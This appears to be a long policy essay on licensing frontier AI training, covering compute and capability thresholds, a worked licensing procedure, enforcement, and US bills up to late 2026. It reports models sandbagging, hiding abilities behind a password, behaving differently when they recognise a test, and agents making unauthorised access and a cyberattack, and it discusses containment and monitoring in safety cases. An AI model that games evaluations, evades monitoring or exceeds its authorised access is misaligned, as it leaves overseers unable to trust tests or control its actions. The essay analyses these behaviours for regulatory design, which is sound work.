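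Heim and Koessler hold that crude measures should trigger cheap and provisional duties, chiefly notification and testing. A developer whose harmless run is caught by a notification rule fills in a form, but under a licensing rule it may face something like the 30-day wait costed earlier at $144 million. Their argument supports using a threshold to decide who must apply for a licence, but not refusing one because a run is large. The EU already lets a developer above its threshold show that its model poses no systemic risk, and a licensing law could offer a similar quick exemption.

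### The dispute over a broad definition

In 2023, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, announced a new Washington group's proposal to license frontier AI development. The group said that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers, but its draft definition of frontier AI was too broad for that. A model would be covered if it met any one of several tests, which included training on more than a trillion tokens and scoring above 70% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

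Readers soon pointed out that the token test alone covered nearly every notable open language model of the previous six months. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens takes 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of 10^26, and would cost about $32,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The MMLU test was almost as broad. Meta's Llama 2 scored 68.9%, and dozens of versions adapted by others already scored above 70%.

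Thomas Larsen, the Center's executive director, answered that the group had deliberately set the line just above Llama 2 because someone might turn a stronger model into something dangerous. He argued that the licensing body needed legal power over every model that might be dangerous, and that this would include some harmless models because nobody could predict abilities exactly before training. Those harmless models would get a fast-track exemption. He dropped the token test, promised to exempt existing open models, and planned a lower tier in which developers would only have to report.

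His reasoning is coherent, but it depends heavily on the exemption. One critic found 3,276 models on Hugging Face by searching for "Llama-2". If each had needed even 40 hours of an official's time, the reviews would have taken about 73 full-time staff a year. Another critic predicted that an agency with thousands of applications would either obstruct everyone or approve almost everything automatically. Either way, it would have less time for the few models it was created to oversee. The Center also lost some trust over the episode. It revised its claim to say the rules would cover only a few laboratories and "people working with their models", and critics replied that this meant many thousands of people.

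But the critics did not settle on a threshold. One participant calculated that if 10^27 FLOP were dangerous and efficiency doubled every year, 10^24 FLOP would be just as dangerous ten years later. A threshold low enough to remain safe for a decade would therefore soon apply to much of the industry. The participant suggested that the law lower the threshold gradually, for example by halving it every year.

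### Capability triggers

A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every company policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. Such a threshold is closer to what the public fears than a count of training operations, and it would cover small distilled models as well as large ones.

But regulators cannot use a capability trigger to decide who must apply before training, because there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's results, and that tests cannot easily prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could also choose lenient tests, and a model might deliberately do badly. For the same reasons, they advise regulators against using "effective compute" for now. This measure multiplies training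 computation by the gain in efficiency from better methods, so a run of 9 × 10^25 operations with methods three times as efficient would count as 2.7 × 10^26, but someone would first have to measure that gain.

A legislature could, however, adopt the regular tests used in a staged licence. Every developer above a low threshold would run these tests during training, but would have to stop and apply for a licence only if a dangerous ability appeared. Developers of harmless models would pay for the tests but would not have to wait for permission.

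### A threshold that moves

Alternatively, the legislature could set a number and let an agency change it, as both the American order and the EU law did. Under the lapsed 2024 bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes at least every two years, but only Congress could have made them. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, one that took 10^26 operations at the start of those two years would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by the end, before Congress had begun to debate. Heim and Koessler want a review at least every couple of months. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so the law would also have to specify whether a new threshold applied to a run that had already started.

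Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, the government would examine roughly the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index of several risk measures rather than on computation alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also favours thresholds that change over time, though Cohere develops models and so has an interest in the rules. Examining a fixed percentage of models gives officials a predictable amount of work. But a developer cannot know a model's rank before training it, so a training licence would have to rely on a forecast or last year's cut-off.

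A relative threshold can also stop covering runs that are still dangerous. Suppose the law covers any run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far, and the largest used 5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25. If the largest run a year later is five times bigger, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26, and a run of 10^26 that needed a licence the year before no longer does. That is reasonable if experience has shown such models to be safe, but otherwise reckless.

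### Rules for large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. The rules would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The regulator would not have to decide how to count experts or failed runs. The rules would cover a company's small models and unreleased research models, and could also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

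Entity-based regulation would leave an obvious gap for small companies with ambitious projects. If the law covered only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, a smaller company could spend $50 million on a single run, which would buy about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at the 2024 prices, and remain outside the law. Falling costs would widen this gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want entity-based regulation to be the only kind, and they leave open how strict the duties should be.

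The regulator also cannot use a spending test to decide which runs need permission, because a large developer trains everything from tiny experiments to its main product. If a covered company had to apply for every run, the regulator would repeat the Center for AI Policy's mistake, though only within a handful of firms. The regulator could instead require permission only for runs above a compute threshold, or for runs that the company expects to surpass its best existing model, and apply security and containment duties to all the company's work. Companies below the spending limit could be required to notify the regulator of runs above the same compute threshold, so that it would at least know about the $50 million run before training began.

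## How an application would be judged and a licence enforced

Once a threshold has settled who must apply, officials need a procedure for deciding each case. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete procedure, taken mostly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, describes how a government could build a similar system gradually, starting with a duty to give notice. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, adds licences for data centres and for products built on a licensed model.

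Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using 100,000 rented chips for about three months. It would need a licence under *Certified Safe*, where the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and under ControlAI's plan, where it is 10^25.

| Step | What Larkfield submits | Who judges it | What failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The computation it plans to use | Agency staff | Hiding the run is an offence |
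| Application | Design, timetable, forecast of abilities, safety case | A board of officials and outside experts | A request for more evidence, or refusal |
| Security inspection | Access to its data centre and offices | Inspectors | Repairs, or a move to a safer site |
| Checks during training | Test results at agreed points | Inspectors and the board | Stricter precautions, or a pause |
| Release decision | Evidence for each requirement, and the model itself | The board | More tests, changes to the model, or a narrower release |
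| After release | Incident reports and new test results | Inspectors | A fine, suspension or revocation |

### From notice to permission

Larkfield first talks to the agency informally, while its engineers are still choosing a design, so officials hear about unusual features early and can begin preparing tests for them. Larkfield then formally reports how much computation it plans to use. *Certified Safe* would let officials apply the threshold flexibly and call in a slightly smaller run with a novel design. That would catch some runs that a fixed threshold misses, but developers would be less sure whether they needed a licence.

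The agency then appoints a board of senior officials and independent machine-learning experts. Larkfield must describe the model and its data, give a timetable, list its safety measures and show that every site holding the model is secure. It must also forecast what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints, with reasons and a margin of error. For example, it might predict that the half-trained model will solve between 40% and 50% of a set of hacking exercises.

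The precautions must be strict enough for abilities somewhat beyond those forecast. If Larkfield overestimates the model's abilities, it pays for unnecessary precautions. If it underestimates them, the run could be stopped when the model proves more capable than expected. The forecast partly answers the objection that a regulator has nothing to examine before training, because the board can use it to examine how well Larkfield understands its own methods. It is a weaker guide to particular dangerous skills.

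The safety case brings this material together as an argument. Its main claim might be "this run will not cause serious harm outside the company". That would be true if thieves cannot copy the weights, the model cannot leave its isolated environment, and staff would notice and stop an attempt. Each of these narrower claims needs evidence, such as an outside team's failed attempt to break in or a drill in which staff halted a run. The board can then dispute each step of the argument separately instead of giving a general impression of the company.

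Some researchers would attach a probability to every claim. Suppose the isolation fails in one run out of 100, and monitoring misses one failure out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, there would be one unnoticed escape in 10,000 runs. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, both the isolation and the monitoring failed. If the same overworked team runs both, the figure could be much closer to one in 100. A good board would spend much of its time looking for such common causes.

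Belfield would have independent assessors review the safety case. If the regulator is still not assured that the risks are low enough, the run should not go ahead. He compares this to the permission governments already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The British version of ControlAI's plan goes further and prohibits anyone from developing or deploying a system without a robust safety case for its dangerous capabilities, even below the compute threshold.

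Inspectors also check security. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels. The third would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. According to Belfield, no AI company had reached the third level in 2024. A law requiring the fourth level then would have been a ban in practice. The requirement would have to rise in steps, and Belfield expects companies to need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels. *Certified Safe* proposes letting data centres obtain a security certificate in advance, so that Larkfield could rent a certified site without waiting for a new inspection.

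*AI Regulation*, Avin's flowchart of the whole process, adds a trial. The developer first trains a small version and gives it to outside evaluators, and may scale up only if nothing alarming appears. If something does, the developer stops, reports to the regulator and publishes a warning to other developers. A trial with 1% of Larkfield's computation would use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, so the law would have to require it as part of the application.

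If the board is satisfied, it issues an authorisation that names the model, the timetable, the total computation, the data centres and the precautions.

### During training and at release

Larkfield tests the model at each checkpoint. Suppose that halfway through training, the model solves 65% of the hacking exercises instead of the predicted 40% to 50%. Larkfield must then revise its later forecasts and, if it now expects a much more capable model, strengthen its security. The board can order a pause if it would not have permitted the training run based on the revised forecast. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world after a third of its training.

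A pause that left the chips idle would cost Larkfield $4.8 million a day, at $2 an hour for each chip. Larkfield would have a strong reason to argue that a surprising score was a fluke, so the law needs to state who decides and how quickly.

While the model is training, the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and Larkfield plans a test for each one. Doing this work before training ends saves months and lets the agency respond to what it learns. If the checkpoints suggest that the model will be able to use the internet on its own, for instance, the agency can add a requirement about its behaviour online.

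Larkfield carries out the tests after training. Officials watch some of them, repeat a secret sample of them, and run others that Larkfield has never seen, using full access to the weights. If the model fails a requirement, Larkfield can offer more evidence, retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release, perhaps to vetted companies only. The approval lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. Unlike ordinary release approval, it also covers use inside the company, so Larkfield's engineers cannot use the finished model while the public release is under review.

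ControlAI would also require a licence from any business that builds an application on Larkfield's model. Applications that do not significantly raise the model's capabilities would be approved automatically. A successful model may have many thousands of business customers, so the system would depend on automatic approval as heavily as the Center for AI Policy's proposal depended on its fast track. It would be simpler to require a licence only from customers who retrain the model in ways that add dangerous abilities, though someone would still have to define which kinds of retraining count.

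After approval, Larkfield reports incidents and near misses, gives notice before retraining the model, and repeats its tests as people find better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Inspectors can recommend a fine, a suspension or the loss of the licence. The FAA used a comparable power in 2024, when it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had examined the aircraft. Suspending the licence would not recall published weights, so the board would have to be much surer before it allowed an open-weight release.

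### What drugs, aircraft and reactors can teach

All three industries need permission before the product is finished. A drug company applies before it tests a new drug on people, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes up to 30 days to review the application. The company usually completes three phases of trials before approval, and each phase can last from a few months to four years. Nuclear operators submit a safety case to build a plant and another to run it. An aircraft maker agrees on a list of requirements with the FAA, then shows through flight tests and other evidence that the design meets each one. FAA pilots repeat some of the flight tests.

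The procedure for certifying aircraft suits AI best because its requirements can be adapted to new designs. Most requirements come from a standard code, and the FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 it set for the Airbus A380. An AI agency could likewise begin with a short code and add conditions for a model with new abilities.

But the code works because regulators know what to measure. One rule requires emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, which anyone can check with a light meter and a clock. The expected number of casualties from the main hazards of a commercial rocket launch must not exceed 0.0001, and engineers can calculate that number from the paths of falling debris. Nobody can yet write such a rule for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. *Certified Safe* lists five difficulties serious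 enough to defeat the whole scheme unless much more research is done, including writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them.

Regulators in the older industries also learned from accidents. Congress gave the FDA power over new drugs in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The agency has since collected decades of data on how drugs cause harm. An AI agency would have a few years of data, mostly about small accidents, and might write rules to prevent those while missing a larger danger of another kind.

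A drug is the same substance in its trial and on sale, but a model's behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and software around it, as OpenAI's repeat of its evaluation showed. An approval therefore has to cover the model together with these, and officials must review it again when the model or any of these changes. Models are easier to regulate than aircraft in one respect, because copies of the weights are identical and the agency needs no separate inspection of the factory.

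Drug licensing would also be too slow to copy exactly. Clinical trials can take a decade in total, whereas AI companies release a new generation of models every year or two, so models would be long out of date by the time they were approved.

### Whether a test can carry a legal decision

Aircraft also behave the same whether or not they are being tested, but an AI model might not. Volkswagen put software into 11 million diesel cars that lowered their emissions during laboratory tests and let them rise on the road. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by training a model to imitate a weaker one unless the user types a secret password. Researchers have already built models like this.

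A model may also behave differently under test without its developer having planned it. Since 2025, evaluators have repeatedly seen models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and some models behave better in such cases. Mistaking a real task for a test is also dangerous, as when Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated ones. In either case, the result shows how a model acts in the situation it believes it is in, which may not be the one the law is concerned with.

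Models that recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability can greatly affect licensing decisions. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it in 80% of those models and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. A regulator relying on the test refuses eight dangerous models and nine harmless ones, and approves two dangerous ones. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide the ability, the regulator refuses only four and approves six. It still refuses the same nine harmless models, whose developers might reasonably go to court.

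Tests also become too easy. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that nearly every benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, becomes useless within a few years because the best models solve almost all of it. By 2026, the strongest models had exceeded the range of several major test suites, so evaluators could give only a lower limit on how capable they were. For Larkfield, a forecast that the finished model will score 98% to 100% gives almost no information about its abilities, since a moderately stronger model and a vastly stronger one would both score in that range.

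A test sample of ordinary size can also easily miss a serious but rare failure. Anthropic initially found six runs with unauthorised access, or about one in every 23,500 evaluation runs. At that rate, a regulator that repeated 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rate depends on how many of the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so it does not measure the models' own tendencies.

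Because of these weaknesses, today's evaluations can support a decision to restrict a model better than a decision to approve one. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, officials have good evidence that it can, and they can defend strict conditions or a refusal in court. If it fails to break in, they have learned much less. An approval should therefore rest more on what inspectors can check directly, such as whether the test environment is isolated and whether staff can shut the model down in time.

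The agency must also choose how precisely to word its requirements. A fixed score is easy to apply and to defend in court, but developers will train their models to reach it, and it may soon be out of date. A broad principle, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, lasts longer but leaves more to officials' judgement. *Certified Safe* favours starting closer to broad principles and making them more specific as the agency gains experience. That is probably right for the first licences, though it would make early decisions harder for applicants to predict or, if refused, to challenge.

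### Finding a run without a licence

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need expensive buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few companies can make. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply of AI chips involve only one to three companies, while goods under international nuclear controls have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. He would let companies collect large numbers of advanced chips only if they obeyed the rules.

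ControlAI's compute licence applies to any cloud company or data centre that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, the rated speed of about 320 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A site of this size would need just over three years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. One reason to set the limit this low is that a developer could divide a run among several sites. To finish 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, it would need 13 sites just below the limit, all working together at full speed.

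The revoked American executive order of 2023 required reports only from sites a thousand times faster than ControlAI's limit, at 10^20 FLOP per second. A site just below that threshold could have completed 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 in 12 days without appearing in the reports. But ControlAI's limit would cover many universities and ordinary businesses with a few hundred chips. A legislature could require these smaller sites only to register, and apply the full licence, with its duty to track the hardware, to sites ten or a hundred times larger.

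Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Without such checks, Larkfield could rent a quarter of its computation from each of four companies, and each would see only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold. The agency would have to combine their reports and trace the owners of any shell companies that Larkfield used. In Avin's flowchart, the cloud company itself must turn away a developer on a sanctions list.

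Customer checks do not help if Larkfield owns its data centre. For the largest sites, Belfield suggests continuous reports of how busy the chips are, without details of the work. An auditor could also send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. Inspectors would visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the reports were accurate.

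Keep the Future Human describes a stricter version, in which the chips enforce the licence. A chip would perform a fixed amount of training and then stop until it received a new permission. Officials could halt a run by simply not renewing the permission, which would be useful when a company refuses to cooperate. But anyone who controlled the permissions, or stole the keys to them, could also shut down a large part of the economy's computing. Such a system needs years of testing before a law can rely on it.

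*Certified Safe* regards unlicensed training as a fairly easy problem and secret use of a model as a hard one. This is convincing for a run of Larkfield's size. Copying a finished model to another server and letting a few engineers use it requires no new training run, so none of the methods above would reveal it. As training becomes cheaper, small unlicensed runs will also become harder to find.

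### Employees and penalties

To detect secret use, the regulator depends heavily on people inside the company. The Volkswagen fraud came out in 2015 when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told American officials about the software. The Securities and Exchange Commission also rewards people who report financial wrongdoing, and awarded them more than $500 million in 2021. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in 2024 for a right to warn the public about dangers. A licensing law could protect such people from dismissal and let them report directly to the inspectors. If the OpenAI staff who saw the early signs of trouble had reported them to a regulator, it might have asked questions that the company's leaders did not.

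Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the low chance that the regulator catches an offender. Suppose Larkfield would gain $2 billion by secretly using an unapproved model and has a 20% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make the offence unprofitable on average. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over fraud in the approval of the 737 MAX, but a fine of that size would be far too small in this example.

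A developer may fear losing its next licence more than a fine. Because rivals overtake each model within about a year, a company that could not train a successor would soon lose its customers. The threat is weaker if the company expects a model trained in secret to give it a lasting lead, or if the government relies on the company's products. ControlAI would let the regulator delete a developer's systems and pursue it under criminal law. Avin would make it a serious crime to train a model in the highest category of risk. Personal criminal liability could deter executives who might treat a fine as a business expense, but prosecutors would have to prove what those executives knew.

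### Staff and deadlines

The FAA employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to certify aircraft. An AI agency could start much smaller. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to matter, each with one or two frontier runs a year. If twenty applications a year each occupied fifteen specialists for six months, the agency would need 150 specialists. If a low threshold raised the number of applications to 200, it would need 1,500, more than the FAA has for aircraft.

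Even 150 people would be hard to find. According to *Certified Safe*, only about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI work in government, where pay and research opportunities are worse. Academics could sit on the boards, and developers could run routine tests under supervision. But relying on the applicant is also risky. In 2014, Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement on crew warnings, and it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

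Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests models, and ControlAI would turn both into regulators. The American institute would become an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties serving staggered terms. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the British institute should remain a technical body without regulatory powers. Companies may well be more open with scientists who cannot refuse them a licence. But a separate regulator would compete with the institute for the same few experts, so it should at least be able to borrow the institute's staff. In the United States, LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new law, although the Defense Production Act and export rules could support parts of it.

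Even a well-staffed agency will sometimes miss a deadline, so the law has to state what happens then. Under the 1938 drug law, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days, a period Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. If a training licence is granted automatically when the deadline passes, the developer is in effect only notifying the agency, which has a limited time to object. An overworked agency will then let through the most complicated cases, which are often the most dangerous. If the application is instead refused automatically, Larkfield pays $4.8 million for each day the agency is late, and officials who want to avoid blame have little reason to hurry.

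A provisional start would be a reasonable compromise. Once Larkfield had passed the security inspection, it could begin training on the planned date, but it would have to stop after a tenth of the computation, about nine days in, if the board had not yet decided. The early model would probably be weaker than those the company already had, so the risk would be small, and the board could examine that model as well as the plan. The agency should also become faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while the number of approvals rose.

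## United States bills that would require a licence, permit or charter

No American statute requires permission to train an AI model. Since 2023, members of Congress have published five proposals that would require it or come close to doing so. The bills from 2024 and 2025 would not restrict training but would apply when a model is released. The two proposals from autumn 2026 would require a company to get permission to be in the AI business at all.

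| Proposal | What it covers | Permission to train or to release | Who decides | Main conditions | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | A licence for the developer, at an unspecified stage | A new independent body | Risk management, testing, incident reports | No amounts given | An outline, never a bill |
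| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Models above 10^26 FLOP | None to train; an official may forbid release | An under secretary of commerce | A government-designed test, security standards | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | Lapsed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Models above 10^26 FLOP | None to train; release only after joining a testing programme | Department of Energy runs the tests | Disclosure of code, data and weights | At least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee |
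| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Models from 10^25 FLOP; superintelligence at any size | Both, after an initial pause | A new Department of AI | A charter, inspections, approval of each release | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | In committee in both houses |
| National AI Charter Act (2026) | Every "AI company" | A charter to operate; approval to release high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority, depending on the company's value | Government tests, a shutdown mechanism, limits on ownership | Perjury charges, civil penalties, orders to split up | A framework, not introduced |

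### From a licence to a test

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their one-page framework in September 2023. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, and it could audit applicants. The framework has no compute threshold and leaves open whether a developer needs the licence before training or only before release. The senators never turned the licensing proposal into a bill.

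Five senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. A new office in the Department of Commerce would have designed a test of how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The bill limits that test to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so officials could not have required a developer to test whether a model resists human control. The bill also covers only models that users in the United States can access, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. It would probably not have covered an unreleased research model, like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

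A final decision could have taken nine months, because an official had 90 days for the first review and 90 for a second if the developer asked for one, and the Secretary had another 90 for an appeal. The criminal penalty applied only to models that the official had already prohibited. The bill did not expressly require a developer to wait during the review, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. Without such a rule, a developer might have published a model's weights in the first week, and a later prohibition would have achieved little. The office's authorised budget was $50 million, which is about $333,000 for each of the 150 specialists estimated earlier for twenty applications a year, with nothing left for computing.

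In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would not require a licence. LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a Department of Energy programme that developers would have to join, disclosing materials such as code and training data. Because developers would only have to take part and disclose, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would also hold a second copy of any model weights it collected, which thieves would have good reason to target.

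In effect, the bill would postpone the decision about licensing. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, according to Congress.wiki. Officials would also develop options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50. The idea has some Republican support beyond Hawley, since a proposal from Senator Blackburn's office contains an Energy Department programme of the same name.

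### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced this bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some news reports date it to 3 September, but on that day *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, described it as forthcoming. The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a system of authorisation that would follow the pause.

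The sponsors narrowed the ban's definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their early summary covered any system that could match people across a broad range of tasks, a definition that a prosecutor might have applied to existing models. The later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

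The ban also covers systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, and this part could affect companies much sooner. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement, where an AI system helps build more capable successors. OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July 2026. The model behind them could be illegal or not, depending on whether the legal test is what a model can do or what it tends to do in normal use. OpenAI's repeat of its evaluation showed that the two can differ widely. The ability to find software flaws also helps the people who repair them, so a department that ordered its removal would weaken some defenders too.

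The pause would immediately stop work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to The Standard, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system during the pause, or from deploying one that was still unreleased. Applied literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a security flaw, so a workable pause needs an exception for repairs. Companies could presumably keep selling the models they had already released and use their chips to run them.

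The 10^25 threshold is low: a run of that size cost about $7 million at 2024 prices. The 9 × 10^25 run used as an example earlier is nine times this threshold but just below the one in the 2024 and 2025 bills. Smaller runs would remain legal, so if methods became three times as efficient during a one-year pause, a developer could stay just under 10^25 and still produce a model that would previously have taken almost 3 × 10^25.

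The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This would keep the department from approving applications before it knows how to judge them. But a hiring shortage, a budget dispute or the Senate's refusal to confirm a secretary would prolong the pause, even if the waiting projects were safe. The 2024 bill gave a much smaller office a year to write its standards, so a new cabinet department would probably need longer. Requiring Congress to vote on any extension past a set date would remove part of this problem.

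**The authorisation system.** Stan reports that developers and sellers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department once the pause ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) adds that each advanced system would need federal approval before deployment. By these accounts, the bill would license each company once and then each release, but would not require separate permission for each training run. Regulators would therefore not have to judge a model that does not yet exist, but a chartered developer could begin a dangerous run without anyone reviewing the plan, unless the department made review a condition of the charter.

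Wilkins reports that laboratories holding a charter would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. According to Tom's Guide, the secretary could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. These powers would apply to products and also to internal models, which neither earlier bill clearly covered.

Executives and outsiders who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, while other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive intended to build a forbidden system. A company could lose its assets or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution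 and a permanent end to its business. The threat of dissolution would deter even the richest developer, but officials might hesitate to dissolve a company on which hospitals or the military depended. Tom's Guide also mentions fines and the loss of authorisation, which officials could use more often.

Sanders' office defends the bill partly by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to halt or delay work if their safeguards fell behind. It accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises. That accusation goes too far, given the pauses of 2026, but under the bill the companies would no longer decide for themselves when to resume. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill.

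### The National AI Charter Act

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, released her framework on 1 October 2026. It would require every AI company to have a charter. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so the number of applicants is impossible to estimate.

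Market value is a poor guide to danger. A company worth $5 billion that sells transcription software might need the approval of Congress, while a laboratory worth $900 million could plan a frontier training run and deal only with the authority. A single funding round could also change a private company's value enough to move it from one procedure to the other. The argument for the threshold is that if a few companies become powerful enough to influence their regulator, elected representatives may be harder to capture than an agency, and they would have to defend their votes in public.

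But Congress is badly placed to make such decisions. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can change a company's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A filibuster or a veto could therefore block any large company's charter. Modern national banks, the framework's model, apply for their charters to an official called the Comptroller of the Currency. Jayapal's procedure for large companies is closer to the early republic's, when Congress itself chartered the Bank of the United States for 20 years at a time. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second bank's charter in 1832, after it had become an election issue.

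Every charter would expire after ten years unless the company won reapproval. The public could then reconsider the company's conduct as a whole, including its incidents and its treatment of workers, without having to prove a particular offence. Expiry would do little to control individual models, since one charter could outlast five to ten generations of them. Executives would sign 40 quarterly safety certifications in that time. A company with two years left on its charter might also find it hard to finance a data centre that takes ten years to pay for itself, and politicians could demand favours in return for votes to renew the charter.

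Day-to-day safety would depend on other conditions. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and an independent chief safety officer would report to each company's board. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. Using isolated facilities is a sensible response to the 2026 incidents.

Other parts of the framework concern economic power more than safety. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and a chartered company could not operate in search or social media. Amazon, for example, owns data centres and develops its own Nova models, so it would have to give up one of those businesses. Separation could help enforcement a little, because a cloud company would report on a training run more reliably if it did not own the developer. The framework also requires union seats on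 boards, payment for copyrighted works and a new tax on certain uses of data. These requirements may have merit, but each adds opponents to a bill that would already have many.

### Plans and audits without permission

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to prepare safety plans, undergo audits and report incidents. It would let the government issue emergency orders but would not require developers to hold a licence. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would impose similar basic duties. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would require audits twice a year and fine companies up to $1 million a day. It would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

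Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Larkfield, the imaginary developer planning a three-month training run, could not start without a charter. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could start on the planned date, and officials who wanted to intervene would have to learn of the danger and act in time. This avoids delaying harmless projects but depends on prompt reports, and OpenAI took eight days to notice suspicious activity after its agents had entered Hugging Face. Audits every six months, as in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, could miss Larkfield's run because it could start and finish between two of them.

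The fine in that draft might also be too small. If an auditor told Larkfield to stop training, its idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, almost five times the maximum fine for continuing, so a company that considered only the money would keep training and pay the fine. A plan-and-audit law therefore needs either larger fines for continuing a dangerous run or an order that a court can enforce. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could serve as the latter.

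### Whether training is speech

Opponents would almost certainly challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that protection covers training a model or publishing its weights, so both sides argue from older cases about software.

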